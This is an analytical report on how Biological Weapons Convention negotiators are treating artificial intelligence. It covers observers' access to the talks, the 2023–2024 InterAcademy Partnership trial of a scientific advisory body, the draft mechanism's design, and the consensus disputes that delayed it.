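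Countries can also bring their own specialists. CBW Events reports that 33 experts from developing countries attended the August 2026 session with help from a sponsorship programme funded by Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NTI's call for applications to its "Next Generation Biosecurity Delegation", a scheme for newcomers, offered people aged 18 to 35 travel support to attend the December 2025 session. This delegation represents no country and has no part in the negotiations. Such schemes may produce useful delegates in ten years, but they have little effect on the current draft.

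Private briefings are harder to document, but their effect fades. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how science advice works. But diplomats change posts every few years, and in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie estimates that perhaps only a handful of the diplomats representing countries in February 2026 had been through that training. He thought the lack of experience showed in some of their remarks. Anyone who wants delegates to understand AI therefore has to keep repeating the basics to new diplomats, while AI itself changes faster than diplomats change posts.

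### Access to the room

Speaking in the plenary should be the most visible way for outside groups to address all the delegations at once. But at the annual Meeting of States Parties, Russia's objections to how observers take part have prevented the adoption of rules of procedure, and the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings dealt only with formalities. In December 2025 the chair suspended the meeting for consultations that were supposed to last 20 minutes but took 90. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none of them explicitly supported Russia. The meeting closed the same day, so the dispute over observers also kept governments from delivering their own statements in the debate, and they submitted them in writing instead.

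Russia could make a better argument about regional balance than about the rules. Most of the outside groups that organise events on AI and biology are American or European, and delegates keep hearing from the same few institutions. Paying for more experts from other regions might correct this, but keeping observers quiet would not.

A great advantage of side events is that they do not need consensus. On the day the 2025 meeting collapsed, the United States still held its event on AI and verification.

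Access to the drafting has also narrowed. In August 2025 observers could sit in on all the informal consultations, at least until Russia made its remark about papers. A year later, delegates spent most of three days in small closed meetings. By then they were settling the wording of individual paragraphs, which governments usually prefer to do in private. The closed meetings meant outside experts could not hear which objections they needed to answer.

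The science advisory mechanism would meet in closed session. Under the rules delegates discussed in February 2026, an observer would need written approval from its chair and would have to be a citizen of a state party. The nationality rule would exclude few AI specialists, since very few countries remain outside the treaty. Australia pointed out that this rule could cause trouble for bodies such as the World Health Organization, and the delegates left the matter open. The approval requirement is likely to matter more, because a cautious chair could keep AI companies out.

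Even where access is free, many delegates cannot use it. Some delegations have only one person available most of the time. On 19 August 2026, five drafting groups were at work, and the American and German lunchtime event on AI overlapped with a UNIDIR panel on the biotechnology industry. On 21 August, UNIDIR's session on practical tools overlapped with RAND's presentation. Small delegations, which probably have the least expertise on AI at home, have to choose between sessions, while large ones can send somebody to each.

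Side events also leave little record. The Working Group's report does not include what anyone said at them. UNODA keeps the programme online, sometimes with a presentation. The UN's *AI and the BWC*, a timetable entry for an event on 11 December 2025, gives only a title, a room and a 45-minute slot. The UN's *BWC Industry and AI*, for an event two months later, is just as brief. A delegate who missed these events, or took up a post the following month, could not learn from either entry what was said.

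### From a request to a government's text

The Tianjin guidelines, which are not about AI, are the clearest case of experts' wording reaching the draft report. Scientists wrote them, and governments then brought them to the treaty's meetings. The United States argued for endorsing them at the 2022 Review Conference, but in December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed only those guidelines. The text was short, finished and backed by powerful governments, yet it became vulnerable when one of those governments changed its position.

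The dates don't support other apparent successes. In February 2026 delegates agreed that the advisory mechanism's small expert committee should have up to 25 members. The scientific board of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 25, and UNIDIR's speakers presented it as a model, but only six months after delegates had agreed on the number. Meyer had been using that board as a template since August 2025. Nelson's digital verification exercise resembles the American plan to use AI for verification, but President Trump announced that plan before UNIDIR published the recommendations.

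Delegates do not seem to have taken up Nelson's main request. When they discussed the mechanism's "broad themes" in February 2026, they argued about whether the Review Conference must choose them by consensus. Guthrie's account does not mention anyone proposing AI as the first theme. Meyer spoke about AI-designed viruses in August, on the same day as "Outbreak Unknown", but he cited recent reports of the research, not a request from an outside group. An expert may have suggested the remark to him in private without outsiders knowing.

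Since December 2025, Meyer has dropped amendments that only one delegation supports, so an expert who wants an amendment adopted needs support from at least two governments. He has also refused to reopen agreed paragraphs. When Germany returned with new support for a change to one, he rejected it because accepting it would set a precedent.

Less than two weeks before the final session, Khotcholava (2026) argued in a commentary for UNIDIR, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. By then, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft.

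## The 2023–2024 trial run of a scientific review of AI

In 2023 and 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran a trial of the kind of scientific review that the treaty lacks, using AI as the topic. It worked with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to test whether the design most governments seemed to prefer for the science advisory mechanism would work.

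That design was a "hybrid" in which a large body, open to experts from every state party, would take a first look at a subject and a small body would then study it closely. According to BWPP (2023), a considerable majority of the speakers who expressed a preference in August 2023 already favoured a hybrid. The InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016), a summary of an earlier meeting, had already covered who should sit on an advisory body, who should pay for it and how often it should meet.

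### The two meetings

The organisers first planned a single meeting, then realised they needed two to test a hybrid. They held the first meeting online on 14 November 2023 to stand in for the large open body. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that more than 75 experts from 40 countries attended.

To suit different time zones, the organisers ran the same three-hour programme twice that day and asked each person to attend only one session, so the "large body" never met as a whole. It also had little time to get into detail. The agenda, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), allowed 35 minutes for the benefits of AI, 35 for the risks and 35 for deciding what to ask the smaller group. Only people the organisers had invited could attend.

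The smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, from 26 to 28 February 2024. It had 38 participants from 32 countries, and the organisers invited another 20 people to observe online. After an introductory session on the first afternoon, the group had two days to work. Peter McGrath of IAP chaired it, with four vice-chairs and two rapporteurs, and other people played the role of the treaty's Implementation Support Unit. Jonathan Forman, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, acted as science adviser, and his main task was to write the report.

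At least one participant in the exercise also had a role in the real negotiations. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Draft Agenda Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) lists Peter Ahabwe, a Ugandan health official and one of the exercise's vice-chairs, as a "Friend of the Chair" for science, meaning someone who coordinates talks on that topic for the Working Group's chair.

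### Choosing the subject and the experts

The organisers chose AI themselves because machine learning had attracted much attention in 2023. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024) explains that the organisers kept the subject broad at first so that the online meeting could narrow it for the Trieste meeting.

There is little sign that the online meeting in November narrowed the question for the Trieste meeting. The November meeting considered the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity, and the Trieste meeting added international cooperation, which made its question broader if anything. In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), the Trieste participants also acknowledge that their small groups raised many of the same issues as the online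 meeting. This matters because narrowing the question is the main technical reason for having a large body before a small one.

The organisers found experts through the national academies, their other contacts and referrals from states parties. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality, but also sought a balance of regions, sexes and career stages. In Trieste they left countries off the name tags to remind everyone that they were there as individuals. The hosts themselves were inconsistent on this point. In the InterAcademy Partnership's press release *IAP Convening Global Biosecurity Experts in Trieste* (2024), one co-president says that the meeting is for technical experts only, while the other calls the participants "representatives from many BWC States Parties".

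### Writing a report overnight

Forman drafted the report overnight between the two working days. The draft agenda called for a text of about two pages, half an hour to read it and a little under three hours of formal discussion, with a coffee break in the middle for sorting out disagreements. The participants would informally endorse a revised version that afternoon.

They accepted a preliminary version, which the organisers then edited further and circulated. The published text is about ten pages long. The organisers estimated that an established advisory board would need around a month for the same process.

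The participants accepted the text as "an accurate record of the meeting discussions", which did not require them to agree that its contents were true. A participant who thought a colleague's point was nonsense could still accept that the colleague had made it. The text also made no formal recommendations, so nobody had to decide whether to support one.

### What the experts concluded about AI

The experts regarded large language models and biological design software as highly relevant to the treaty. They were fairly restrained about the danger, noting that turning AI's digital outputs into a germ or toxin takes a laboratory, production equipment and skilled staff. They also noted that there had been no reports of concrete attempts to develop a biological weapon with AI.

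Their most specific worry was protein design, which they thought had "immediate relevance" to the treaty. Software that helps design protein drugs could also help design highly toxic proteins or prions, which are infectious proteins. They also worried that someone might use AI to redesign a known pathogen to cross between species. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists study these possibilities.

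Several of the other risks involved uses of AI besides design, such as concealing illicit work, finding weak points in a country's health system, and producing fake research papers with manipulated data. The participants called targeted disinformation a "tangible challenge" to biosecurity because it could hamper the response to an outbreak and damage confidence that states were complying with the treaty. Disinformation deserves more attention than it usually gets in Geneva, because the treaty has no inspectors to check an accusation.

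The list of benefits was longer and included earlier warning of outbreaks, faster development of vaccines, screening of DNA orders and help in tracing the source of an attack. If governments agreed to put their confidence-building measures in a shared digital space, AI could summarise them, which would be useful because few people have time to read them. AI might also detect patterns of secret purchases. However, the experts warned that this kind of monitoring might harm privacy and human rights. They also doubted that it could establish intent, which is a serious problem because the treaty's ban depends on purpose.

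The participants most emphasized the need for a continuous review of AI and its use in biology, and suggested making it a standing item on the agenda of a future advisory body. They also thought delegates would benefit from a primer on the various AI tools, what they can and cannot do, and what it takes to turn a digital design into something physical.

These are effectively recommendations, but they all concern further study, and none would require a government to regulate anything. A mock advisory body was also likely to find plenty of work for a real one.

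### Where they differed

The participants disagreed about how much AI mattered. Some experts saw it as a potential "game-changer" that could make biological weapons easier, faster and cheaper to create. But there was also concern that talk of AI would distract governments from traditional biological threats, which are more probable and may offer an easier route to a weapon. The participants noticed that their conversations kept drifting towards the risks, even though they had listed many benefits.

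They also reached opposite conclusions about the gap between richer and poorer countries, expecting AI to narrow it in one discussion and widen it in another. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's technical report, the conclusions differed because the optimistic discussion covered access to the tools and ignored the cost of running and maintaining them. The pessimistic conclusion therefore seems better founded. It is also the one that would matter to governments that see cooperation as what they get in return for joining the treaty.

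The participants recorded concerns on both sides of the regulation debate, including that too many rules might harm biosecurity and that controlled access might keep useful tools from scientists who need them. They also noted that open data is easier to check, but that publishing it can expose sensitive information.

The report does not indicate how many people held each view, so a delegate can't tell whether a concern came from one participant or from half of them. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule explains the lack of names, but the organisers could still have counted how many people shared each view.

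CBW Events (2026) reports that in the February 2026 negotiations, some delegations wanted the advisory mechanism to adopt its reports by consensus, but many of them would accept a "some say this, some say that" report. The Trieste text is largely a report of that kind. It shows that such a report can cover many topics quickly but can also leave readers with no idea which side has the better evidence.

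### The procedural lessons

In a separate write-up of the procedure, the organisers concluded that the hybrid had worked. They thought each meeting made its own contribution and that the two-stage design was more than a political compromise. They also saw benefits in temporary working groups on particular topics. They advised that AI requires people from outside the life sciences, including social scientists, and that someone has to handle visas. They wanted governments to decide in advance how to select members and topics, balance openness with confidentiality, and get the results to the people who need them.

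This is sensible advice, but the organisers overreached when they called the exercise "compelling evidence" that an advisory mechanism would be feasible and beneficial. They were evaluating their own exercise, and they had nothing to compare the hybrid with, such as a small group that had met without a larger one first. The overlap between the two discussions suggests that a small group alone might have produced much the same list.

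The organisers also credited much of the success to the academies' networks, which helped them find suitable people in dozens of countries. A real body would depend on the people governments nominated. Some governments would send excellent scientists, and others might send whoever was available or could be relied on to be cautious.

The exercise also left out most of what makes the treaty's meetings difficult. Participants had no instructions from their governments, and no government could veto the subject, the experts or the text. The trial therefore cannot show whether states parties would let a real panel study AI, or how they would respond to findings they disliked. It is encouraging that experts from 32 countries could discuss AI and biological weapons for two days and produce a readable text, though this was probably never the main doubt.

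One of the group's two rapporteurs, Kayhan Azadmanesh, came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and the science adviser came from an American government laboratory. According to CBW Events, Iran is one of two countries that raised objections in recent Working Group sessions. Scientists from Iran and the United States could work on the same text about AI when the text committed nobody to anything. This doesn't make agreement any easier to reach, but it suggests that the main obstacle lies with governments.

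### From Trieste to the draft

The organisers discussed the results with UNIDIR at a webinar in April 2024 and presented them to delegates at a side event in Geneva that December. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC*, a news item about the side event, reports that 26 people attended in person and more than 50 online. Attendees, including representatives of Iran and Pakistan, asked about the roles and challenges of an advisory body. McGrath was more cautious than the procedural report had been, telling the audience that the concept needed further refinement before and even during implementation.

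The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 contains much of the Trieste model. It has a large body and a small one, temporary working groups that can include outsiders, experts who serve as individuals, and reports that include minority views. Like the trial, it also calls for a balance of regions and sexes. But the trial can't explain much of the basic structure, because most speakers with a preference had favoured it before the trial began. CBW Events (2024) found fewer delegates arguing for the alternatives in August 2024. The trial may have helped to reassure some delegates, but so may another year of talks.

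The draft leaves out the standing item on AI and the science adviser, though it would add three staff to the Implementation Support Unit to support the mechanism. It would put "eminent persons" on the small committee, whereas the organisers had wanted a mix of career stages, and it does not mention social scientists.

### What has dated

The participants expected the main themes of their small-group discussions to stay relevant for at least five years, and most have so far. Governments still disagree about access to technology, and making a weapon still requires physical work.

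Some of the statements about what AI could not do have held up less well. The experts wrote that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. AI has since overcome this limitation for viruses, at least, as the reports of AI-designed viruses that Meyer cited in August 2026 show. The experts also wrote that models could not reason their way to research questions and hypotheses, though they noted that the lack of creativity in forming hypotheses might become less of a constraint over time. Today's leading models can do this, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

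These errors are a better argument for continuous review than anything in the procedural report. If the experts had written their primer for delegates in spring 2024, its section on the limits of AI would have needed rewriting while the Working Group was still negotiating who should write the next one.

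## The proposed science advisory body and how it would examine AI

The science advisory mechanism that the Trieste group rehearsed exists only as a draft decision, which a Review Conference would have to adopt. The third annex of the BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 gives the full text, parts of which delegates amended in February and August 2026. Under the draft, the mechanism's functions would be "advisory and consultative". The mechanism could study AI and make recommendations, but governments would decide what to do about them.

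### The three bodies

The largest body is the Science and Technology Review Group. Every state party could nominate one expert, so the group could have 189 members. They would meet four days a year, go over the topics states assigned and write a broad first review.

The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 members, would start from that review. It would meet twice a year for three days and write a report with findings and recommendations. If a question needed closer study, a temporary working group of up to 15 people could look into it by a set deadline. The group could include people from outside the mechanism if they were citizens of states parties.

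A chair and two vice-chairs would run all three bodies. Under the October draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties would appoint them. A version that delegates discussed in August 2026 would let the Review Group choose them from its own members, and CBW Events reports that most of the draft paragraph on this is now agreed. The change would give experts more say than diplomats, although governments would have nominated all of those experts.

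According to BWPP, when governments debated the structure in August 2023, some still wanted only a small board and others only a body open to everyone. An open body gives countries with few biologists a seat and makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings as somebody else's, but 189 people cannot write a useful report in four days. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) suggests a way to combine the two. They wrote it for the International Science Council, a worldwide organisation of scientific unions and academies, and Forman also wrote the Trieste report. The paper describes the Review Group as a large research team that collects far more material than 25 people could, and the committee as the editor that cuts it down for policymakers.

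That is a good use of a large group, but people with other jobs would have to do most of the collecting between meetings. Attending may also be difficult. The October draft let Review Group members take part online, but in August 2026 delegates accepted a Russian proposal that both standing bodies meet in person in Geneva. South Korea kept only a sentence allowing the committee to hold additional informal meetings online. The October draft provides for paying committee members' costs of taking part, but not those of Review Group members. A poor country could therefore have a seat in the Review Group but be unable to afford to send anyone, even though the group's main purpose is to include everyone.

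### Who would sit on the committee

Governments would nominate candidates for the committee, and the Review Conference would appoint the members after consultations. The October draft calls for people from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations, but does not list AI companies. Somebody who builds biological models could still qualify through a university post or join a temporary group, but the drafters do not seem to have had AI developers in mind.

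Forman and colleagues want the mechanism to include AI and robotics specialists, social scientists, and people who can explain science to diplomats. They also suggest that governments find candidates through an open call, as the World Health Organization does for some of its advisory groups. Any government could hold an open call on its own, so this is one of the few improvements that other delegations in Geneva cannot block.

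States have disagreed more about regional balance. According to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a machine-made transcript from 18 August 2026, one draft called for membership "with due reflection of" equitable geographical distribution. Niger objected that this promised only an effort to achieve balance, and proposed "reflecting equitable geographical representation" to make balance a requirement. South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand and Iran were among the proposal's supporters. Many delegations also wanted the standard UN phrase "gender balance", while Russia and Iran preferred wording about equal opportunities for men and women. The United States opposed all of this language without giving a reason.

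A committee that examined AI design tools would need to know how the tools work and how a hospital or ministry with little money would cope with the consequences. Uganda, which has frequent outbreaks, told the United Nations meeting on 21 August that it would be shocked if experts discussed such things without anyone from countries like it. The argument against a regional requirement is that seats are limited and only a few countries have many specialists in biological AI, but a committee of 25 has room for both kinds of knowledge. The wording was still open at the end of the session.

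### Conflicts of interest

The October draft required experts to tell the chair about any conflict of interest and allowed the chair to ask them to stand aside. By August 2026 delegates were discussing a weaker paragraph under which members "should" submit a statement to the Implementation Support Unit. Germany pointed out that delegates had deleted the parts of earlier versions that dealt with the consequences of a conflict.

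Meyer kept asking what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the government that had nominated the expert should lose its right to nominate anyone for a few years. Nobody had a full answer. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the expert's membership. Italy thought the damage to the reputations of the expert and the country would be a deterrent.

Russia opposed including the paragraph. It said that Russian experts do not normally make such statements, that the nominating government should vouch for its expert, and that unfounded accusations could be used to block the body's work. India proposed making disclosure voluntary, but Panama replied that this could undermine the mechanism. Canada and the United States said that scientists routinely declare interests and rarely lose their place as a result.

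The countries that want disclosure have the better case. For example, many of the people who know most about biological AI models work for the companies that build them, own shares in them or take research money from them. Excluding these people would leave the committee short of expertise, so it makes more sense to include them and tell readers about these ties. Russia's worry about false accusations is reasonable, but limiting the consequences of an accusation could address it. CBW Events described the questions as unresolved, and its later reports from the session do not mention a settlement.

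### Choosing the subject

In the October draft, a Review Conference or a special conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties can assign specific topics within them. Under a later version, which Meyer read out on 18 August, the Review Group would discuss topics from the Review Conference and "any additional topic" that states parties approve. Delegates agreed a text on this three days later. The body could examine AI either as a theme, as one of UNIDIR's panellists has proposed, or as an additional topic between conferences.

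Forman and colleagues warn against tying the experts too closely to subjects that diplomats choose once a year or once every five years, because science may move on in the meantime. They would let the experts propose subjects themselves, while keeping the advice useful to governments. They also want the mechanism to scan continuously for new technologies, hold informal talks with diplomats, and ask governments what they did with its advice.

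To choose among subjects, they suggest that the Review Group score each one from 1 (low priority) to 5 (high priority) on some or all of ten criteria:

- relevance to the treaty
- maturity of the technology
- novelty
- urgency
- the need to raise awareness
- potential for use in weapons
- potential benefits
- global impact
- feasibility of regulation
- degree of uncertainty

AI models that design biological sequences, meaning new strings of DNA or protein, would probably score well on most of these criteria, except perhaps feasibility of regulation. That criterion is whether there are "clear approaches for regulation and oversight", but the paper doesn't specify whether a subject should gain or lose points when there are none. If it loses points, AI could rank lower because it lacks clear approaches, even though that is why governments need advice about it. The paper presents the criteria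 as a starting point, so the experts could easily fix this.

### Consensus and temporary groups

Under the October draft, both standing bodies adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". The draft's meaning of consensus is unclear when a report records disagreement. Delegates were already discussing this in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The sensible reading is the one used in Trieste, where participants agreed only that the text was a fair account of what people had said. On a stricter reading, a single expert could hold up the report.

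Forman and colleagues defend consensus because governments find it hard to ignore a conclusion shared by experts from every region. They consider minority views risky because governments may judge a dissenting opinion by the dissenter's nationality. They propose making firm recommendations only where the experts agree, and explaining the disputes elsewhere without mentioning nationalities. They also suggest rating confidence in findings as high, medium or low, which would have made the Trieste report more useful.

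Under the October draft, any government could block a temporary group at two points. The committee recommends a group, and the chair proposes it to all states parties under a "silence procedure", which means the proposal passes unless a government objects in writing by a deadline. The chair then has to find enough money, and the list of members goes through a second silence procedure. Governments have some reason to want this control, since they pay for the mechanism and may fear an inquiry aimed at one country's laboratories. But a study of AI is most useful when it starts quickly, and a government that disliked the subject could stop it without explaining itself in public. It would be better to let the committee start a group within an agreed budget and let states end it afterwards. In August 2026 delegates agreed a revised paragraph, which says that such groups "may be established for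 a specific time".

### How often the experts would report

Under the October draft, the committee's report would go to the Meeting of States Parties every year. By August 2026 the timing was in dispute, and a misunderstanding made the dispute worse. Meyer asked whether delegates could remove the square brackets around the words "for consideration by the Review Conference". Russia took this to mean that the words would stay, while South Korea, France and Panama thought they would be deleted.

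The United Kingdom then objected that a body which saved up five annual reports for one conference would lose much of its value. Panama said nobody would expect countries to wait five years for approval of cooperation projects, so they should not have to wait that long for scientific advice. Singapore also wanted annual reports. Russia cited Article XII, which includes new science in the Review Conference's work, and Cuba and Iran would not accept reports to the annual meeting. Niger suggested annual reports and a consolidated one before each conference. Meyer gave up for the day, complaining that they had "lost half an hour for nothing".

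The next morning he bundled ten provisions of the science annex for a small group to discuss, according to the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. With Pakistan as facilitator, the group agreed within hours that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Niger had suggested something similar.

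Countries that wanted annual reports got most of what they asked for. However, the agreed wording sends the reports to states "through the Review Group", the route Iran had pressed for. This large body of government nominees would receive the committee's reports before states did, and might soften a finding that some governments disliked. The compromise also refers to "states parties" and not to their annual meeting, whose role Meyer had set aside as too contentious, so a report on AI could reach every government without any meeting being clearly responsible for discussing it.

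### A request to review AI design models

Suppose a government asks the 2027 Review Conference for a review of AI models that design biological sequences, and the conference ends in mid-December, as the last one did. Under the October draft, governments would then have 60 days from the chair's letter to nominate experts, and the list of nominees should go out at least 45 days before the Review Group meets. Those periods add up to 105 days, but the draft also says the group should meet within 90 days of the conference. If the letter goes out in early January, the first meeting would be in about mid-April 2028. The committee's dates below are guesses that fit its two meetings a year.

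| Date | Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | The Working Group adopts its report | Any state party |
| 14–16 December 2026 | The Meeting of States Parties sets the conference dates | Any state party, though these meetings have usually managed formalities |
| December 2027 | The Review Conference creates the mechanism | Any state party |
| December 2027 | The conference makes AI design models a topic | Any state party |
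| December 2027 | The conference appoints the committee | Any state party, if the disputed words "by consensus" stay in the text |
| April 2028 | The Review Group writes its first review | Any of its members, on the strict reading of consensus |
| June and September 2028 | The committee writes its report | Any of its members, on the same reading |
| December 2028 | The Review Group sends a report to states | Any of its members, on the same reading |
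| Late 2032 | The next Review Conference decides what to do | Any state party |

December 2028 is optimistic. When Iran proposed sending the committee's work through the Review Group, Germany noted that the group might already have held its annual meeting. Unless its members could approve the report in writing or meet again, the report would have to wait until spring 2029. A temporary group would take longer still, because it could begin only after the committee had met and states had twice raised no objection.

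The timetable could also slip by five years. Meyer told delegates in August that the Working Group might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put its decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise the conference might only begin a process and leave the results to the next conference in 2032. According to the United Nations, Meyer also said on 20 August that he had "no doubt" delegations would reopen some of the text they had already agreed when they met in December.

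So the first report would come about a year after the request, and a binding decision about five years after the request. Anthropic published its judgement of one new model's biological risks in September 2026 and of another in November. If a two-month gap were typical, that company alone would release about six models while the experts prepared their first report, and about 30 before the 2032 conference. These are general models, and specialised design tools may be released at a different pace. But some of what the Trieste experts wrote about AI's limits was out of date within two and a half years, half the time between the request and the decision.

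A report in late 2028 could still be worth reading if it explained which steps between a digital sequence and a living pathogen remain difficult, and where a government could intervene at home without waiting for 2032, rather than ranked particular models. That advice would go out of date more slowly than a ranking.

The mechanism might not last beyond that conference. Delegates have agreed that the next Review Conference will decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, but they have left open whether the decision needs consensus. If it does, one government that disliked a finding about its AI industry could end the mechanism by blocking its renewal. A mandate that continued unless states agreed to end it would protect the experts much better.

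### What it would cost

In August 2025, the Implementation Support Unit produced 13 pages of cost estimates for the mechanism and the other science measures, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, CBW Events' catalogue of the group's documents. CBW Events reports that the unit also estimated the cost of a proposed working group on verification. Meeting for 20 days a year, that group would cost about US$600,000 annually, or roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's current budget. The science mechanism's two standing bodies would meet for ten days, so a rough estimate at the same daily rate puts the cost of their meetings at about $300,000, or 15 per cent of the budget.

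That leaves out the committee members' travel and any new staff, and the staff could easily cost more than the meetings. The October draft is inconsistent about the number of new staff. Its science annex adds three full-time posts for this mechanism alone, but another part of the draft creates only three posts for all the new work, including the cooperation mechanism. If the science body took all three, the countries that care most about cooperation would have good reason to complain.

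These sums are small for governments, but unpaid bills already put the treaty's meetings at risk and could delay a review of AI even if nobody objected to it.

### No power over developers

The mechanism would have no authority over AI companies, so it could not make them hand over a model, run a safety test, answer questions or delay a release. Forman and colleagues stress that the treaty bans weapons and does not govern science, and the draft would not change that.

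A temporary group could invite company staff to its meetings, and the developers who briefed delegates in August 2026 might well accept. But although the meetings would be closed, attendees could include nominees from defence organisations in rival countries. A company that had found a way to make its model design something dangerous would be unlikely to want to describe it there, and its government might forbid it. The experts would probably have to rely mostly on published research and whatever test results companies were willing to share.

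The committee could still propose that governments require testing of biological design models before release, because the draft includes advice on national and international governance of science among the mechanism's functions. Each government would then decide whether to adopt the proposal. The decisions of the United States and China would matter most, because several of the leading developers are based there. Either country could also prevent such a proposal by keeping the subject off the agenda.

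Many other governments may have nobody ready to act on the advice. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of research that could be misused for weapons. They suggest that a respected official in the UN's disarmament office reply publicly to each report and explain why it matters for policy, as the head of the chemical weapons organisation does for its scientific board. This would take little effort and would give busy ministries a reason to read the report. Making the reports public would also help, but the October draft says only that findings "may be posted online".

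## How consensus and bargaining slowed the decision

Most governments in the Working Group want the science advisory mechanism or would accept it, but by autumn 2026 the group still had not agreed to create it. The group's report needs consensus, and it covers all seven topics of the 2022 mandate as well as the two proposed mechanisms. A government that is unhappy about trade sanctions can therefore hold up a review of AI even if it doesn't object to the review.

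### Why science waits for cooperation

Delegates have designed the science and cooperation mechanisms as a pair. The cooperation mechanism would also have a large body open to every state party, a small Steering Group to oversee its work, and a fund to pay for projects. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two draft decisions would mirror each other, which CBW Events took as a sign of how closely governments link the mechanisms politically.

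Pairing the science body with cooperation gives bargaining power to the countries that care most about help with peaceful biology. If the science body came first, the richer countries that want it would have less reason to compromise on cooperation. The tactic is sensible, but any quarrel about cooperation can also delay the science body.

The hardest of these disputes is about sanctions, which the draft calls "unilateral coercive measures", and refusals of export licences. Some importing countries want a way to challenge a refusal, while exporting countries want the final say. In August 2026 the chair, Frederico Meyer, took sanctions off the plenary's agenda and asked India, later joined by Norway, to consult on them. India and Norway got a paragraph on trade restrictions accepted by using language from earlier Review Conferences, but part of it was still open when the session ended.

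The fund has caused almost as much disagreement. India reminded delegates that the original idea was for all states parties to pay into it through their regular dues, and that they had made it voluntary to reach consensus. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund, while South Africa said its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult. By August 2026 delegates were arguing instead about who could donate. The Netherlands wanted to allow money from the European Union, which is not a state party, and said that otherwise the Netherlands itself was unlikely to contribute. The United States objected to donors from outside the treaty, but everyone else who spoke in the plenary wanted a wider pool of donors.

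In February 2026, a proposal to let large donors observe the Steering Group met Russia's longstanding objection to observers speaking at the treaty's meetings. Under the proposal, a state party would qualify by giving at least 10 per cent of the fund's annual target, and any other donor by giving at least 20 per cent.

None of this concerned AI, but it used up time. On the last day of the December 2025 session, delegates spent the whole plenary on the cooperation mechanism, apart from a short break to adopt a procedural report. They did not discuss the science annex in plenary that week. According to CBW Events, one delegate complained in a corridor about the long discussion of what to call a meeting while people were dying of preventable diseases.

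### From the 2023 timetable to the last week

The Working Group adopted a timetable by consensus at its first session. It set aside days specifically for the two mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. BioWeapons Prevention Project (2024) interprets this as a clear expectation that delegates would settle the basic details by the end of 2024. The 2022 conference had encouraged the group to finish all its work by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth anniversary year.

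| Session | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15–16 March 2023 | Elects a chair and adopts the timetable |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | Discusses science and cooperation |
| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | Receives competing papers on verification |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | Returns to science and cooperation |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Russia stops the plan for a special conference |
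| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | Discusses the chair's rolling text |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | Misses the 2025 target with about half the text agreed |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Raises the agreed share from about 60 to 75 per cent |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Ends with 93.5 per cent agreed formally or informally |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Outcome unknown on the opening day |

In 2024 work on the two mechanisms was moving faster than work on anything else on the agenda, and Littlewood and Lentzos thought the group might deliver recommendations on them early in 2025. Meyer wanted a special conference, an extra meeting of all states parties, to adopt both mechanisms that year without waiting for the other topics. He circulated a draft decision on 8 December 2024.

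Four days later, Russia halted the closed consultations. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that the dispute was over whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions also applied to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms. Meyer said the next morning that, as a result, delegates were being told to finish every agenda item before either mechanism could start. On that timetable, he said, the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old".

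Guthrie's *Fifth Session closure* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2024) prints the speech in full because Guthrie had never seen one so furious in international diplomacy. Nearly 40 speakers followed, many of them expressing regret. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading of the text agreed there. A conference's president does not have the final word on what its decisions mean. But Russia had accepted a timetable that dealt with the mechanisms early, and it raised its interpretation on the second-to-last evening of a two-week session, when nobody had time to answer it.

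The supporters of a special conference did not give up immediately. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, said that the two governments would convene one if a majority of states parties asked, and France had a declaration ready to sign. Then 39 countries set out their own reading of the mandate in a working paper. They were far short of a majority of the 187 states parties at the time, and most of them were European. Even if a majority had signed, Russia could have objected again at the conference, unless the others broke with custom and voted. The UN's official yearbook, published by UNODA, records only that "one State party objected".

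If the plan had worked, the science body could perhaps have held its first meetings in 2026, about two years earlier than is now likely. Russia was only partly to blame for the delay, because Iran also wanted delegates to agree on everything at the same time.

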